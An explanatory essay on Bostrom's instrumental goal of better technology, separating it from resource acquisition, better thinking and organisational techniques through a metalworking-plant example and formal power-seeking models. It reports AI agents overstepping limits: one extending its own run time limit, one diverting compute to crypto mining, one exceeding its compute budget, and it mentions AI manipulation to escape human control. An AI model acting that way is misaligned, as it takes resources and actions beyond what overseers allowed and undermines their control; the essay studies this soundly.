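Most agents are probably somewhere between these extremes. For example, a plant might buy 100 MWh of electricity a day at a fixed price, with no limit on how much it can buy. The better furnace cuts the electricity cost of each unit by a fifth. If the number of units the AI wants is proportional to that cost raised to the power −ε, where a larger ε means a stronger response to a lower cost, output rises by a factor of 1.25^ε. Since each unit needs a fifth less electricity, the plant's electricity use changes by a factor of 1.25^(ε−1).

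| Response to lower cost (ε) | Units per day with the better furnace | Electricity per day (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 1,118 | 89 |
| 1 | 1,250 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,562 | 125 |

An efficiency improvement leads the AI to use more electricity only if ε is greater than 1. So if an AI is looking for a more efficient furnace, we can't infer whether it will take more resources from others or leave more for them. We would need to know how quickly extra output loses its value to the AI.

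Extra resources can also make technology worth having. Suppose a licence to use the better furnace design costs the equivalent of 300 units a day, however many furnaces the plant runs. With 100 MWh, the design adds only 250 units, so the AI should turn the licence down. With 200 MWh, it would add 500. The AI might therefore have reason to pursue more resources and better technology together, even though it has no reason to pursue either alone. The following table shows this for an AI that could buy another 100 MWh at 11 units per MWh.

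| Plan | Extra units per day | Extra cost, in units | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 100 MWh more | 1,000 | 1,100 | −100 |
| Buy the licence | 250 | 300 | −50 |
| Do both | 1,500 | 1,400 | +100 |

Someone who assessed the two proposals separately would predict that the AI would pursue neither. Together they are worth pursuing because the better furnace also increases the yield from the new electricity, which adds 250 units a day that neither change would bring alone.

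Bostrom relies on both kinds of connection when he argues that a superintelligence would want resources far beyond a modest level. He first points out that the value of resources depends on what an agent's technology lets it do with them. With mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal, including running the agent faster or creating backups. At the plant, this corresponds to getting more units from each MWh. He then argues that mature technology would also make resources much easier to acquire, especially once self-copying probes could collect them in space. This corresponds to a fall in the price of electricity. If a MWh cost 9 units instead of 11, buying more would be worthwhile even with the old furnace.

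Bostrom argues that an agent that cares less about the distant future may still keep acquiring resources, because it discounts the resources a later acquisition uses as well as those it brings in. Suppose launching another probe in a million years would use 10 units of resources and bring in 12 soon afterwards. If the agent discounts everything at that date by a factor of a thousand, it values those amounts at 0.010 and 0.012, so launching is still worthwhile. Discounting could make a project not worthwhile if the resources were used long before the return, as they might be in the research needed to build the first probe. An impatient agent could therefore decline to develop the technology even though it would have kept launching probes if someone had given it one.

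### Reasons to treat them as one goal

One reader of Bostrom's 2014 book suggested that all of its shared instrumental goals could be grouped under the goal of having more resources serve one's final goals. By protecting its final goals, an agent ensures that the resources it controls will keep serving them. Better thinking helps it control those resources effectively, and better technology turns them into more useful ones. The grouping also covers some goals that Bostrom doesn't list, such as trading with others or spreading one's values to them.

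The plant example partly supports this idea. Output is the number of units per MWh multiplied by the number of MWh, so a 25% rise in either has the same effect. We could say that the better furnace gives the plant 125 "effective" MWh. Economists often describe technical change this way, as if it increased the quantity of an input. If we only want to know how much an agent can achieve, a single measure of effective resources may be enough.

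But better technology and more resources affect other people differently. If the AI takes 25 MWh from a shared supply, others have 25 MWh less. If it copies a furnace design, the owner can still use the design but may lose an advantage over competitors. An agent can also apply a method to a thousand plants at once, whereas it can use a MWh only once. These differences affect how likely the agent is to come into conflict with people, which is one of the main reasons to predict its instrumental goals.

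Buying knowledge also differs from buying electricity. Rosenberg and Stern recount a paradox that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer can't judge what information is worth without knowing it, but once the buyer knows it, they no longer need to pay for it. An AI can meter a sample of electricity before signing a contract, but a seller who shows the AI the furnace design has more or less given it away. Patents reduce this problem, but without them, an agent looking for better technology may have to do its own research even when someone else already has the answer.

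Formal models might settle whether we need to distinguish better technology from more resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent in a universe made up of regions. At each step, the agent assigns each of its resources to at most one region. The resources in a region determine which actions the agent can take there, and an action can change the region, use up resources or produce new ones. The agent chooses the plan that leads to the final state it values most.

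Their main result concerns a region whose state the agent doesn't care about. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that draws new resources from a region and eventually recovers any resources it used, as when solar panels generate the energy it took to make them. Suppose a cheap lunch would supply the resources for a plan in other regions that is better than anything the agent could do in them without extra resources. Then every optimal plan draws resources from the region, so the agent's indifference to it doesn't protect any people who live there.

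This model has no separate variable for technology. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing a machine or technique as one of the agent's resources, which makes available actions that exchange some resources for others. A furnace design, for example, would let the agent turn 0.08 MWh and some metal into a finished unit. The theorem then covers techniques as well as energy, but only because the model counts both as resources. We could still apply the fixed-input test in this model by keeping the agent's metal and energy the same and comparing what it can make with and without the technique.

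Treating technology this way also loses some of what makes it distinctive. The model's rule that a resource can be in only one region at a time suits a lathe but not a recipe. A modeller could give the agent a thousand copies of the recipe, but would then have to add that copying it takes almost no resources. The agent also knows in advance what every technique would do. It can acquire a technique but can't be unsure whether it will work, so the model leaves out most of what happens in research. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient.

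In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use a more abstract model with only states, actions and the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another. They measure the power of a state by how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible goals. Suppose the value of each final outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that can reach only one outcome gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can reach two can choose the better one and gets 2/3 on average.

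They prove that when a larger set of options contains a copy of a smaller one, and some further conditions hold, most goals favour keeping the larger set. "Most" here means that if we take any goal and consider every way of reshuffling which states it rewards, at least as many of the reshuffled goals favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

This model has no variable for technology or for resources. Having a better furnace and having more electricity are just different states, and they have the same power if the same outcomes are available from both. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources. Their measure of power seems to fit new abilities better than efficiency. A method for bridging a gap that nobody could bridge before makes a new outcome possible, while a furnace that saves electricity does so only if the agent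 can use the electricity for something else.

The two models therefore give the claim that agents would seek better technology no support beyond what they give the claim that agents would seek resources or options. They also don't show that the distinction is useless, since they were built to answer a different question. It still matters to someone judging a particular proposal whether the AI is asking for a new method or for another 25 MWh.

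### What AI systems have done with limited resources

Recent experiments suggest that AI agents often leave large efficiency gains unused. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) tested agents that do AI research using GPUs, the processors that run most AI experiments. To avoid paying for hundreds of real runs, they built a simulated GPU that replays recorded runs to the agent's code. Without help, the agents spent only 52% of their GPU time on work needed for the answer and 22% on unnecessary work. The GPUs were idle for the remaining 26%.

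If the agents had wasted nothing, the same GPUs could have done about 1.9 times as much useful work. An operator could get a similar increase by nearly doubling the number of GPUs, but that would fail the fixed-input test. The savings were well worth seeking because running the agent costs almost nothing compared with the GPUs.

Pakhomov and colleagues removed over 80% of the extra time across five models by writing a set of prompts and ordinary code to guide the agents. Others can reuse this method, so it counts as better technology, but people developed it, not the agents. Asking the agents to finish faster didn't solve the problem, and neither did giving them a job scheduler or telling them to keep every GPU busy, since a GPU can be busy with work that nobody needs. Because the agents did poorly even when told to hurry, they may have lacked skill at managing GPUs more than a reason to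 save time.

In other cases, agents have tried to get more of a limited resource instead of using it better. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early example involving Sakana AI's automated researcher, which could edit the code for its own experiments but had a fixed time limit for each run. *The AI Scientist* (2024), which introduced the system, reports that when experiments took too long, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. Time was the limited resource, so this was an attempt at resource acquisition. Changing one number in a file is much easier than speeding up an experiment, and an agent that places no value on keeping to the limit has little reason to choose the harder option.

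*Let It Flow* (2025), a report on training an AI agent called ROME, describes how the agent diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency, which was neither part of its tasks nor needed for them. Mining turns computing power into money, so it resembles resource acquisition, but this alone doesn't show that the agent had any use for the money. In *RSIGym* (2026), an agent used computing services outside the budget the researchers had set, and they stopped the run.

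We can't infer from these cases how often AI systems prefer more resources to better technology. Researchers have good reason to write about an agent that breaks a limit, but they may never report one that speeds up its code within the limit, because that agent is doing what it was meant to do.

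## Telling better technology from better thinking

Bostrom's example of a faster algorithm for an agent's own mental functions passes the fixed-input test, but it also falls partly under his category of cognitive enhancement.

Suppose the metalworking plant's AI draws up timetables at random and works out what share of the electricity each would waste on idle furnaces. The share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40%. If the AI has time to check only one timetable before work begins, it wastes 20% on average and the plant makes 1,000 units a day. If it then finds an algorithm that checks a timetable in a third of the time, it can check three and use the best, which cuts the average waste to 10% and raises output to 1,125. Or it can still check only one, make 1,000 units, and use the spare computing time for something else. The same algorithm can improve the AI's decisions or reduce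 the computing time they take, depending on how the AI uses the time it saves.

Omohundro's categories overlap similarly. He counts a chess robot's better search algorithm under efficiency and the complete redesign of an agent under self-improvement. But a chess robot's thinking is mostly search, so replacing the search algorithm is already a large part of a redesign. He also counts removing irrationality as self-improvement, which is closer to better thinking in the ordinary sense. If a robot kept playing moves that it had already calculated would lose, it would improve by stopping, even if its search got no faster.

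### Choosing better, or getting more from each choice

One way to tell better technology from better thinking is to list the actions an agent could already take and what each would have produced. If the improved result was on the list, the gain came from choosing better among those actions. Otherwise, technology has made an action yield more or made a new action possible.

The plant could have made 1,250 units yesterday if the AI had picked a timetable that left no furnace hot and empty, so that gain comes from better thinking. The AI could not have brought the electricity per unit below 0.08 MWh with the old furnace, however it used it, so the gain from the new furnace comes from better technology. Learning when tomorrow's deliveries will arrive counts as better thinking, because information is valuable for the better decisions an agent makes with it.

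The test depends on which actions are on the list. If the list contains everything physically possible, every invention is just a good choice and nothing counts as technology. For example, an AI could always have typed out a better program, because it could type any string of characters. The list should therefore contain only what the agent could have done by following methods it already had. This is still vague for software, because an AI may write an entirely new program using only familiar steps.

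We also have to say which action we mean. With the faster algorithm, checking timetables yields more, because the AI can check three in the time it used to take to check one. Running the plant on any given timetable yields no more than before, but the AI picks a better timetable. Bostrom's example is therefore better technology for computing, which an agent can use to think better about everything else. Under the choice test, it can count as both better technology and better thinking.

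### Handing a gain to another agent

We can also ask whether the agent could hand the gain to another agent. The plant could sell its new furnace to a competitor, who would save as much electricity per unit without becoming cleverer. A human manager's sense of which order to start first is much harder to pass on, because the competitor would have to hire the manager or train someone for years. This test works fairly well for people because most of their skills, unlike their tools, are in their heads.

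The hand-over test works less well for software. If advanced agents can download skills from one another, as Bostrom suggests, the AI could send a competitor its judgement about orders as easily as the drawings of the furnace. If an agent can copy everything it knows, all its gains would pass the test, including those that are plainly better thinking.

Asking what the recipient needs doesn't fix the test, because it mostly measures compatibility. Anyone with electricity and metal can use the furnace, whereas a file of changes to a neural network usually works only in a network with the same structure. But a heating element that fits only one make of furnace is still technology, even though most plants can't use it.

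A gain can also fail the test without being better thinking. Workers' tacit knowledge of how to run a particular furnace, for example, is part of the plant's technology even if they can't hand it over. So for an AI, the choice test is usually the better guide.

### Whether intelligence is just efficiency

Some writers define intelligence in a way that doesn't separate better thinking from better technology. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, a defence of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, suggests that "efficiency" would be a better term than "intelligence", by which he means the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. He keeps the familiar word but uses "intelligent agent" and "efficient agent" as synonyms, because he cares whether an agent can achieve its goals in general situations, not how its inner process works.

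In *Efficiency Theory*, Yampolskiy (2011) defines intelligence as the ability to design algorithms more efficient than brute force, which solves a problem by considering every possible answer. Suppose the plant's AI has to put 20 orders in sequence, and the electricity wasted between two orders depends on which follows which. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences, so checking a billion a second would take about 77 years. A method that records the least wasteful way to complete each subset of the orders finds the same best sequence in roughly 400 million steps, or less than a second at a billion steps a second.

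Yampolskiy holds that an agent able to design this method would be showing intelligence, and that the method itself could be said to show intelligence in a narrow domain. Since an AI consists largely of algorithms, replacing a slow algorithm with this one would both improve its technology and make it more intelligent.

An efficient process can serve a badly chosen plan. The AI could install the better furnace, get 12.5 units from every MWh, and use it to make a product that customers have stopped buying. Yampolskiy also notes that programmers can often make an algorithm more efficient by accepting worse solutions. A program that takes a millisecond to find a sequence wasting 15% of the electricity may be worse for the plant than one that takes an hour to find a sequence wasting 2%.

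Someone who thinks intelligence is efficiency could answer that we have defined the process too narrowly. If the process is the whole agent, and only units that customers want count as output, then making the wrong product is very inefficient. This fits Bostrom's definition, which refers to valued outputs. But we would still want to know whether the inefficiency came from the furnace or from the choice of product, because the AI would fix the furnace with engineering and the choice of product with a better forecast of demand.

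Existing AI systems also suggest that carrying out a plan and choosing one are different abilities. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's Claude models can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but are still much worse at choosing which goals to pursue. Having separate words for the two abilities is more useful when they don't always improve together.

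### Tools outside the agent

It is easier to separate tools from thinking if we know where the agent ends. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the body. In their best-known example, Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook and consults it as readily as other people consult their memories. According to this extended-mind thesis, the notebook is part of Otto's mind, so a better notebook would improve his memory.

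The boundary may be even less clear for an AI. Writing for the IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies, John Danaher observes in his review of Bostrom's argument that an AI is itself technological and would probably try to integrate new technology with itself. For example, a database of past orders could begin as a separate program and later become part of the AI's memory.

Bostrom points out that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence, especially if intelligence takes time or storage to maintain. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it attaches itself permanently to a rock, then digests part of its brain. An AI could similarly delete its forecasting program and buy forecasts from someone else.

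We can use the choice test without deciding whether the database is part of the AI. If the database helps the AI pick a better timetable from those it could already have used, the plant's gain comes from better choices either way.

### Why the border matters for forecasts

A better furnace lets a plant make more units, but those units don't usually help anyone design the next furnace. An AI that gets better at thinking may also get better at improving AI, so that each gain helps produce the next. How fast this happens depends partly on what people or machines have to build between gains.

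Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, divide the process into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, training data and other software used to make AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips. This includes mining the raw materials and building the factories, so the loop depends on much the same robot labour as an industrial explosion. Davidson and colleagues stress that their numbers are very rough.

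| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone would keep accelerating | Possible increase before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

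The last column measures effective compute, which counts better software as extra computing power. The probabilities apply only if AI has taken over the relevant work and neither regulation nor conflict interferes.

Progress in a feedback loop accelerates if doubling the total research effort more than doubles what the research achieves. For software, Davidson and colleagues use an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Suppose AI does all the research, its research effort grows in proportion to the quality of its software, and the first doubling of that quality takes 12 months. At 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, so the fifth takes less than eight months. At 0.8, which is also within the range, each takes about 19% longer, so the fifth takes two years. A feedback loop therefore doesn't guarantee that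 progress will keep getting faster.

The three loops don't match the distinction between technology and thinking. Davidson and colleagues define chip technology as the *cognitive* work of research and design, so an AI could in principle do all of it by thinking. But the new chips won't help the AI think until a factory has made them, whereas some software changes need no new training run and might take effect within a day. A forecaster who knows only that an AI has become better at thinking therefore can't tell how soon the next improvement will come. It would be more useful to know which loop the gain belonged to.

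Distinguishing the loops also helps predict who will control the gains. Davidson and colleagues expect that an explosion driven by software alone would give power to whoever already owned the chips and algorithms, possibly a single company. One that needed all three loops would involve many more companies and countries, because it would rely on miners, builders and power stations as well as AI developers. They call their division into three loops natural but somewhat arbitrary. Chip technology, for example, covers both new chip designs, which a factory can often start making within weeks, and new chipmaking machines, which someone has to build and install first.

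### Training code that runs 52 times as fast

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

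The faster code counts as better technology by both tests. It does the same training in less computing time, which nobody could have achieved just by running the old code, and anyone with suitable hardware could use it.

The tests give conflicting results for the improvement from 3 to 52, which is a difference between the models. Both models could rewrite the code, run it, time it and try again. If the newer model did better mainly because it chose better rewrites, its advantage is better thinking by the choice test. But Anthropic can copy the whole model or let customers use it, so the advantage also passes the hand-over test, as technology would. The classification also depends on whose gain it is. A better Claude is a better tool for Anthropic, but an AI that made the same change to itself would be enhancing its own cognition.

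Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real-world training speedups, because they depend heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. They can also make the time saved seem greater than it is. If the original code took 52 minutes, making it 3 times as fast would save about 35 minutes, and going from there to 52 times as fast would save only about 16 more.

### Whether AI research as a whole has sped up

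Speeding up one step of research may hardly affect the whole. AlphaEvolve's faster routine, for example, cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. Amdahl's law describes this limit. If running code takes half of a research project's time, making the code 52 times as fast makes the whole project about 1.96 times as fast, and even instantaneous code couldn't make it more than twice as fast. Anthropic reports that its own bottleneck has moved to code review, since Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

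Estimates by AI companies' own staff are high. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much, although Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also gives reasons to think this estimate is too high, but it adds a different kind of evidence, OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

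That figure shows how much OpenAI puts into AI-assisted research, not how much progress results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that companies may need more automation just to keep progress at its current pace. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that good benchmark scores can also fail to translate into higher productivity, and that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

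Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at choosing what to do next in research. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course and asked various models what they would do instead. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had turned out, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model from November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

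The most direct outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and examining staff surveys, computing and staffing records, and performance data for released and unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

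METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, so the finding doesn't show that AI could do the research alone.

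Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the faster trend becomes clear only when one counts Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. METR's index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

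Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which makes the 80% figure especially hard to check. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details could help other companies go faster. In his reply, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies regularly track measures such as how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital, which would give outsiders more evidence than benchmarks do.

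Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic declared the doubling threshold met, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, the company had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

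## Whether social and organizational techniques count as technology

A better division of work raises the metalworking plant's output from 1,000 units a day to 1,250, as the better furnace does, but without anyone building anything. Suppose four copies of the AI each handle one order from start to finish, and each copy is busy elsewhere a quarter of the time. A furnace that finishes a batch then has to wait for its own copy one time in four. The AI could instead adopt a hand-over rule, under which whichever copy is free brings the next batch, so the furnace would wait only if all four copies were busy at once. If they are busy at independent times and only one furnace needs attention at a time, this happens one time in 256.

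The rule passes the fixed-input test, because the plant still has the same electricity, furnaces and copies. It is also a method rather than a one-off decision, since the copies can follow it every day and another plant could adopt it. But it is only an agreement about who does what, and it isn't obvious that this counts as technology.

### Designed objects, or any means to an end

On the narrow definition, technology consists of the things people design and make, and the physical processes for making them. NYU Press' *Technology*, a reference entry, gives manufactured things as the word's most common meaning, although some scholars also include skills, methods and routines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* starts from "the totality of fabricated means" that people use for practical ends, along with the ways of devising and producing them. It treats technical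 artefacts as material objects that serve their purposes through their physical properties, as a furnace does. A contract doesn't fit this description, because its physical properties can't make a supplier deliver.

Some philosophers define technology more narrowly. Gilbert Simondon argued in the 1950s that an object is technological only if its operation helps maintain the conditions it needs to keep operating, as a machine's can. He classed knives and hammers as mere utensils.

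Bostrom can't have had such a strict definition in mind, because his first example of better technology is an algorithm. We could relax the definition to include programs, but it would then be hard to apply consistently to an AI. Suppose one program controls four loading arms at the plant, and a few lines of its code assign each job to a free arm. Those lines are part of a program, so they count as technology. If four copies of the AI each control one arm and follow the same rule, the arms make the same movements, but the rule looks more like a way of organising workers.

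Requiring that technology be designed doesn't exclude the hand-over rule either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says engineers usually picture their work as a series of steps from a client's needs to a list of functions, then to exact specifications and a blueprint. The AI could design its rule this way. The client needs more units, so the rule must keep any furnace from standing hot and empty for more than a minute, and the specification sets out which copy must respond and how soon.

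The broad definition counts any repeatable means to an end as a technology. The French writer Jacques Ellul held a view of this kind in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used "technique" to mean the methods, in every field of human activity, that people have worked out rationally and made as efficient as they can. He included methods of organisation and propaganda as well as machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ellul thought that technology was becoming the single dominant way of answering questions about what to do, much as science had for questions about what to believe. He denounced this development more than he analysed it.

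The philosopher Mario Bunge cared less about whether a technique was physical than about whether it had a scientific basis. He divided technological theories into substantive theories, about the objects people act on, and operative theories, about action itself. A theory of how aircraft fly is substantive, while a theory of how best to distribute them among airports is operative. For Bunge, technology depends heavily on theory, whereas arts and crafts do not. A hand-over rule that the AI derived from a tested model of waiting times would fit his account of technology well, but one it found by trial and error would be closer to a craft. This distinction between technology and craft is a poor fit for Bostrom's goal, because an agent that wants more units has the same reason to use the rule however it found it.

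In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur defined a technology as a means to fulfil a human purpose. Contracts and legal systems seem to meet this definition, but Arthur noticed that they don't feel like technologies. He suggested this is because they depend on how people behave and organise themselves, whereas we are used to technologies that depend on physical effects.

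In 2001, the economists Richard Nelson and Bhaven Sampat proposed distinguishing physical technologies from social ones. A cake recipe, with its ingredients and steps, is a physical technology, while the way the cooks divide and coordinate the work is a social technology. They called social technologies that have become standard in a society "institutions". With this vocabulary, we can say that a firm has improved its methods without implying that it has improved its machines. But it puts the hand-over rule in the same category as a contract with a supplier, even though an agent may have reason to want one and no use for the other.

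### What Bostrom means by technology

Bostrom has explicitly used the broad definition at least twice. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) defines technology in its widest sense as "the sum total of instrumentally useful culturally-transmissible information". Its examples include tractors and sorting algorithms, but also language, double-entry bookkeeping and Robert's Rules of Order, a manual for running meetings.

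Taken literally, this covers even more than repeatable methods. Tomorrow's delivery times are useful information that one copy of the AI can pass to another, but nobody would call them a technology. Bostrom probably meant information that lasts, since he went on to describe how each generation starts from what earlier ones accumulated.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked whether some future invention might devastate any civilisation that made it, unless that civilisation had far stronger policing or global governance than ours. Here too he used "technology" in its broadest sense, to include institutional designs, organizational techniques and even ideologies as well as machines. The broad definition suits this question because an ideology could in principle do as much damage as a weapon.

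Institutions can also do some of the same jobs as machines. For instance, Bostrom suggests that people could order DNA from a few closely monitored companies instead of buying their own machines to make it. Someone who wanted to prevent misuse could look for either a machine that blocks dangerous orders or a safer arrangement of who owns the machines, and would have reason to compare the two.

It is less clear that Bostrom was using the broad definition when he named technological perfection in 2012. All his examples of technology an agent might want were software or physical engineering. He wrote that technology must be "construed as embedded in a particular social context" to explain why the same machine can benefit one agent and harm another. That point applies to physical machines, so it isn't evidence that he counted social techniques as technology.

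Bostrom's 2014 book seems to separate social skills from technology. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of one of its chapters, lists social manipulation and technology research separately among six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. An AI might use social manipulation to win support or escape human control, and technology research to develop weapons, surveillance or space transport.

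Bostrom's list is weaker evidence than it looks. It also has separate entries for hacking, although the programs that hackers write are technology on almost any definition, and for economic productivity, although better technology is one of the main ways to increase it. Bostrom was listing skills that an AI might have to different degrees, and one skill can easily produce or use what another involves. For example, an AI that was good at research could study persuasion and write down methods that worked.

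Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) credits human brains with both "complex social organization" and the accumulation of technical, economic and scientific advances, listing organization separately from technical progress. His 2014 book of the same title goes further, treating better networks and organizations as one possible path to superintelligence. It also describes a collective form of superintelligence, in which many lesser minds together achieve far more than any of them could alone. Organizational techniques might therefore even belong under cognitive enhancement.

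Bostrom's 2019 definition of technological maturity gives some reason to count organisational techniques as technology. It requires economic productivity and control over nature to be close to the highest levels that could feasibly be achieved. An economy with perfect furnaces would fall short on productivity if they often stood empty because nobody had decided who should load them. The definition does not mention control over people, so it gives less reason to include persuasion.

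### What better management did for textile plants in India

Whether methods of organising work count as technology matters mainly because these methods can have a large effect on output. The best evidence of this effect comes from a randomised trial in textile firms near Mumbai, which Bloom, Eifert and colleagues reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). An international consulting firm spent a month in each plant, comparing the plant's methods with 38 practices common in well-run factories, such as recording defects, servicing looms on a regular schedule and tracking the yarn in the storeroom. The consultants then spent four more months helping the treatment plants adopt the practices, while the control plants received only the initial assessment.

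Adopting the practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year because the plants improved the quality of their cloth, worked more efficiently and kept less stock. A gain of the same size would give the metalworking plant another 170 units a day from the same inputs. Within three years, the treated firms had also opened more plants than the control firms.

The trial included only 17 firms, so the 17% figure is fairly uncertain. The consultants' time, which the firms received free, was also an extra input while it lasted. But the higher productivity came largely from using the existing looms and workers differently, a change that an observer who recorded only new machinery would have missed.

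Nine years after the trial began, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, most of them from the original team, went back to the plants. They found in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020) that the treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread from one firm to another. The most common explanations for dropping a practice included managers leaving and directors having too little time.

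Organizational techniques seem less durable than machines, partly because people carry them out. A furnace keeps saving electricity after the engineer who installed it has left, whereas recording defects helps only while someone keeps doing it. Copies of the AI could all store the hand-over rule, and a new copy would already have it.

*Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2016) compares two rival views of management. On the first, management is like a technology, and almost any firm should produce more by having more of it. On the second, management is a matter of design. Each firm should choose the style that suits its circumstances, so no style should be best on average, and no firm would be better managed than another in any general sense.

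In "Management as a Technology?", Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen scored the management practices of more than 11,000 firms in 34 countries. The results fitted the view that some practices are a technology, which raises productivity across firms, better than the view that the best practices depend on each firm's circumstances. Firms with higher scores tended to perform better, and average scores were higher where there was more competition. Using a formal model, the three economists estimated that differences in management account for about 30% of the gaps between countries in total factor productivity, the part of output that measured inputs such as labor and capital don't explain.

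That estimate depends on the model and on survey data, so it is much less secure than the finding that the Indian plants improved. Successful firms may also find it easier to hire good managers, which would make management look more important than it is. The economists asked whether management has the same effect on production as a technology. Their answer doesn't settle what philosophers should call it, but Bostrom's definition is about the effect on production.

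### Dividing work and dealing with other agents

An organizational technique divides and coordinates work, while a social technique works through the responses of other agents. The two often overlap when the work is done by people. A manager who asks weavers to record defects is organizing their work, but the technique also depends partly on how the weavers respond, since they may object, forget or write down whatever will please the manager.

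Copies of an AI that share a final goal can organise their work without having to persuade one another to cooperate. Suppose one copy can help with another's order, adding 3 units to that order but losing 1 unit from its own. Copies that care about the plant's total output will help as soon as they know the figures. If each copy cared only about its own order, the first would refuse unless the second gave it something worth more than 1 unit in return. A rule requiring such help would then need payments or penalties to make it work.

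Even a singleton would need organizational techniques if it consisted of many copies. Copies that share a goal still have to divide the work, or two of them may go to load the same furnace. Talking to one another about every job would soon become unmanageable, because the number of pairs grows from six with four copies to 499,500 with 1,000. If every copy instead posted its jobs on a shared list, 1,000 copies would need only 1,000 connections to it.

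A singleton that spread to other stars would also need rules that let its probes decide most things by themselves, because a probe ten light years from home would have to wait at least 20 years for the answer to a question. These rules would be useful even if the singleton had no rivals.

Persuasion is different because it needs someone to persuade. Suppose ten plants compete for an extra 25 MWh of electricity a day, which the supplier will give to one of them. If their applications are equally good, each has a one-in-ten chance. A plant that finds a more persuasive way to present its case may win every time. But once all ten use that method, each has a one-in-ten chance again, and all have spent time improving their applications. If all ten instead adopted the better furnace, each would make 250 more units a day.

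The supplier could also learn to recognise the method and ignore it, which aluminium in a furnace can't do. But agents can counter some physical technologies too, as when one side in a war jams the other's radar, so being open to counter-measures isn't enough to make a technique social. Persuasion is social because it can succeed only by changing what another agent does, while most engineering would work the same way if nobody else existed.

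The solar panels add to the total supply of electricity, while the persuasive application only moves 25 MWh from one plant to another. Better persuasion could still be seen as a more efficient way of turning inputs into valued outputs, since the plant gets more electricity from each hour it spends writing applications. The application method may be a technique worth learning, but its benefit to the plant is more resources.

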